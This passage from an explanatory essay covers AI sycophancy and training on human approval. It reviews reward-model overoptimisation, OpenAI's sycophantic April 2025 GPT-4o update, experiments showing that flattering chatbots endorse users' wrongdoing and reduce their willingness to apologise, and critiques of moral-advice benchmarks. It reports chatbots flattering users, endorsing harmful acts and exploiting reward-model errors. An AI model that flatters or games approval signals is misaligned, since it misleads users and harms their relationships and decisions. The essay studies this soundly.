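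The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This happened both when they retrained the language model and when they used a simpler method, which was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. For the simpler method, a short formula fitted the results well:

gold score = d × (α − β × d).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's original behaviour, and d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. The constants α and β depend on the size of the small reward model, among other things. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives these results.

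| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result here than choosing the best of ten, though still a better one than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models each improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

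Random error in the small models' scores (regressional Goodhart) would only have slowed the gold score's rise, so it can't explain the fall. Their scores must have contained errors that optimisation could exploit. A later study by Rafailov and colleagues (2024), cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

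The gold model's score was itself a kind of approval rating, because the model stood in for human judges. The experiment shows that predicted approval can diverge from actual approval, but it can't show whether the approved answers were good. If human judges prefer to hear that they did nothing wrong, a gold model that imitates them perfectly will give higher scores to answers that tell them that.

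### The update that users liked

OpenAI ran into the second problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of truth or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

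OpenAI was already combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

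Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

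The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI is describing its own mistake, and it calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. It gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't tell whether the thumbs-up data alone would have caused the problem. Its account of the decision to release the update is more convincing, because the company admits, against its own interest, that it trusted a favourable approval rating over a warning it couldn't quantify.

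OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of. It would help less with the man who missed the wedding, because he might be very satisfied after a year of hearing that his family is unreasonable.

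### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured people's approval of a chatbot's advice together with what the advice did to them. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers on three sets of material:

- **General requests for advice.** There were 3,027 of these. People endorsed the advice-seeker's conduct in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more, apparently meaning 48 percentage points.
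- **Posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.** Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of them.
- **Statements about harmful or dishonest acts.** One writer was thinking of copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed 47% of these acts on average.

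For the first and third sets, these rates cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the person did. A typical model gave such an answer to 885 of the 3,027 general requests, so its usual response was less blatant than the percentages suggest. The Reddit verdicts are also a kind of approval rating, from a mostly anonymous crowd. So are the judgements of paid online workers, which Cheng and colleagues used in place of the Reddit verdicts with similar results.

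They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of live chat. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

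The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the flattering replies. The scales ran from 1 to 7, except the one for moral trust, which ran from 0 to 7 and covered qualities such as the adviser's truthfulness and integrity.

| Rating | First imagined conflict experiment (804 people) | Second imagined conflict experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
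| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thought the flattering adviser was better and more moral, but it left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. If these people did owe an apology, a developer who chose the adviser with the higher ratings would choose the one that did more harm.

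That assumption is reasonable for the imagined conflicts, where a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, but it is weaker for the live chat, where nobody checked who was at fault. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot condemned them anyway. For example, a woman who has just left a bullying friend may be right not to make amends.

The experiments also had no neutral adviser. If willingness to make amends averaged 5 with the critical chatbot and 4.5 with the flattering one, people who talked to nobody might also have averaged 4.5, which would mean that criticism helped and flattery had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a neutral condition was hard to create because participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit support.

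After Meng raised questions about the study in a letter to *Science*, Cheng and colleagues conceded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human comparison is perfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and they expect different amounts of agreement from each.

Users seem poor at noticing flattery. According to Stanford (2026), participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective, perhaps because the flattering one rarely told them outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. People rated a reply lower when told that it came from an AI system instead of a human, but the reply influenced them just as much.

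### What the follow-up studies found

Warnings don't seem to solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,800 people discuss real disputes with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was sycophantic or describing the harm this can do. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. Better-informed ratings may therefore not be enough, since people can rate an adviser lower and still follow it.

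Flattery may also affect where people go for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal topics with a chatbot for three weeks. People normally preferred to consult friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale among those with a flattering chatbot than among those with a neutral one. The difference is small, but the study included the neutral comparison that Cheng's experiments lacked.

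The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Before making a final choice, some chatted with an ordinary AI model, some with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some with nobody.

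The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Chatting with it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Even a sycophantic model may mention something the user hadn't considered. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chats to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The extra-sycophantic model removed most or all of the benefit of chatting, but it didn't make people's choices more extreme than having no chat.

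These results don't contradict Cheng's, because someone deciding how to invest has less pride at stake than someone deciding whether to apologise, and facts can settle more of the investment decision. The results also show that a flattering model can be better than no adviser, which Cheng's design couldn't test.

The two studies seem to conflict on what users want. Cheng's participants preferred flattery to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings could be true if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) fits this pattern. It tested replies at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering, and people mostly rated the two most flattering levels as less warm. In relationship conflicts, however,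 warmth ratings rose again at the highest level. Developers who maximised approval would then avoid extreme flattery on most subjects but keep it for relationship conflicts, where users are most likely to owe someone an apology.

### Where the flattery comes from

Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy was present before preference training. They took three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training, and tested whether they abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and flattered users when giving personal advice. By the end of the second stage, when the models had only imitated example answers, their sycophancy scores were at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it level or lowered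 it in the rest.

One of the models, SmolLM3, scored 41% on the advice test after the first stage, 77% after the second and 74% after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the examples developers choose matter more than users' preferences, and that developers should address sycophancy at every stage.

Their finding is a useful correction, but it doesn't rule out approval as a cause of flattery. Companies sometimes take example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does, and those models may have learned to flatter from earlier preference training. The three models also learned from fixed collections of preferences, not from a stream of thumbs-up clicks like the one OpenAI added. Preference training may usually increase flattery only slightly, but increase it a lot when a developer gives too much weight to the wrong signal.

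How sycophantic current models seem depends on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini gave way over facts the most but flattered users the least when giving personal advice. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, and found that their ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average. They saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time, which is mildly encouraging, but the problem had not gone away a year after OpenAI withdrew its update.

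### Highly rated moral advice

Chatbots also score well when people rate their moral advice directly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4o for advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

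Flattery is a less likely explanation here than in Cheng's experiments, because the readers were judging advice about someone else's problem. The result is good evidence that people find such advice persuasive and well expressed, and Dillion and colleagues present it as a finding about perceived expertise. But readers can judge clarity more easily than correctness, and those who need an ethicist's advice probably can't reliably tell which advice is correct.

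Researchers often try to avoid this problem by testing models against a list of correct answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models in *Beyond Verdicts*. All but one scored the models' verdicts on cases, and 75% compared the models' answers with a reference standard, often the judgements of crowds. Only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to match.

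They also object that the cases come "pre-packaged", with the morally important facts already picked out, much as the Moral Machine showed visitors exactly who would die. Suppose a manager asks an assistant with access to her emails to move a meeting to Friday, and one email mentions that a colleague's father will be buried that day. A morally competent assistant would notice the conflict without being asked. A model that gives perfect verdicts on written dilemmas could still miss it and send the invitation. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that made models pick out the relevant facts from raw information, and only three that tested whether models request more information when they need it.

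The reference answers can also be poor. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of three categories of ETHICS, a widely cited test. In the utilitarianism category, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two situations, they disagreed with 19% of the official answers. They also point out that many utilitarians don't think pleasure is all that matters. In the category about duties, a model could answer 18% of the items correctly just by knowing what is physically impossible. To get a perfect score, a model would have to repeat answers that the two philosophers consider wrong, and the score wouldn't show who was right.

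### What approval got right

Training on approval has also made language models much better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on people's comparisons of answers. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, an earlier model more than a hundred times its size. The models trained this way also improved on a measure other than approval. On a test built around common misconceptions, they gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Gao's curves also show an initial improvement, with the gold score rising before it fell.

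Most users would endorse this improvement if they knew how it came about. Someone who learns that a chatbot stopped repeating a medical myth because earlier users rated it poorly has no reason to want the myth back. But if the man who missed the wedding learned that the chatbot had excused him because excuses earn approval, he would have good reason to discount what it told him.

Developers could try to train on approval of the first kind by asking judges who have time to check the facts, or by asking users months later whether the advice helped. This comes closer to idealised approval, but it is slower and more expensive than counting clicks. It also requires moral judgement, because someone has to decide whether to ask the man or his sister.
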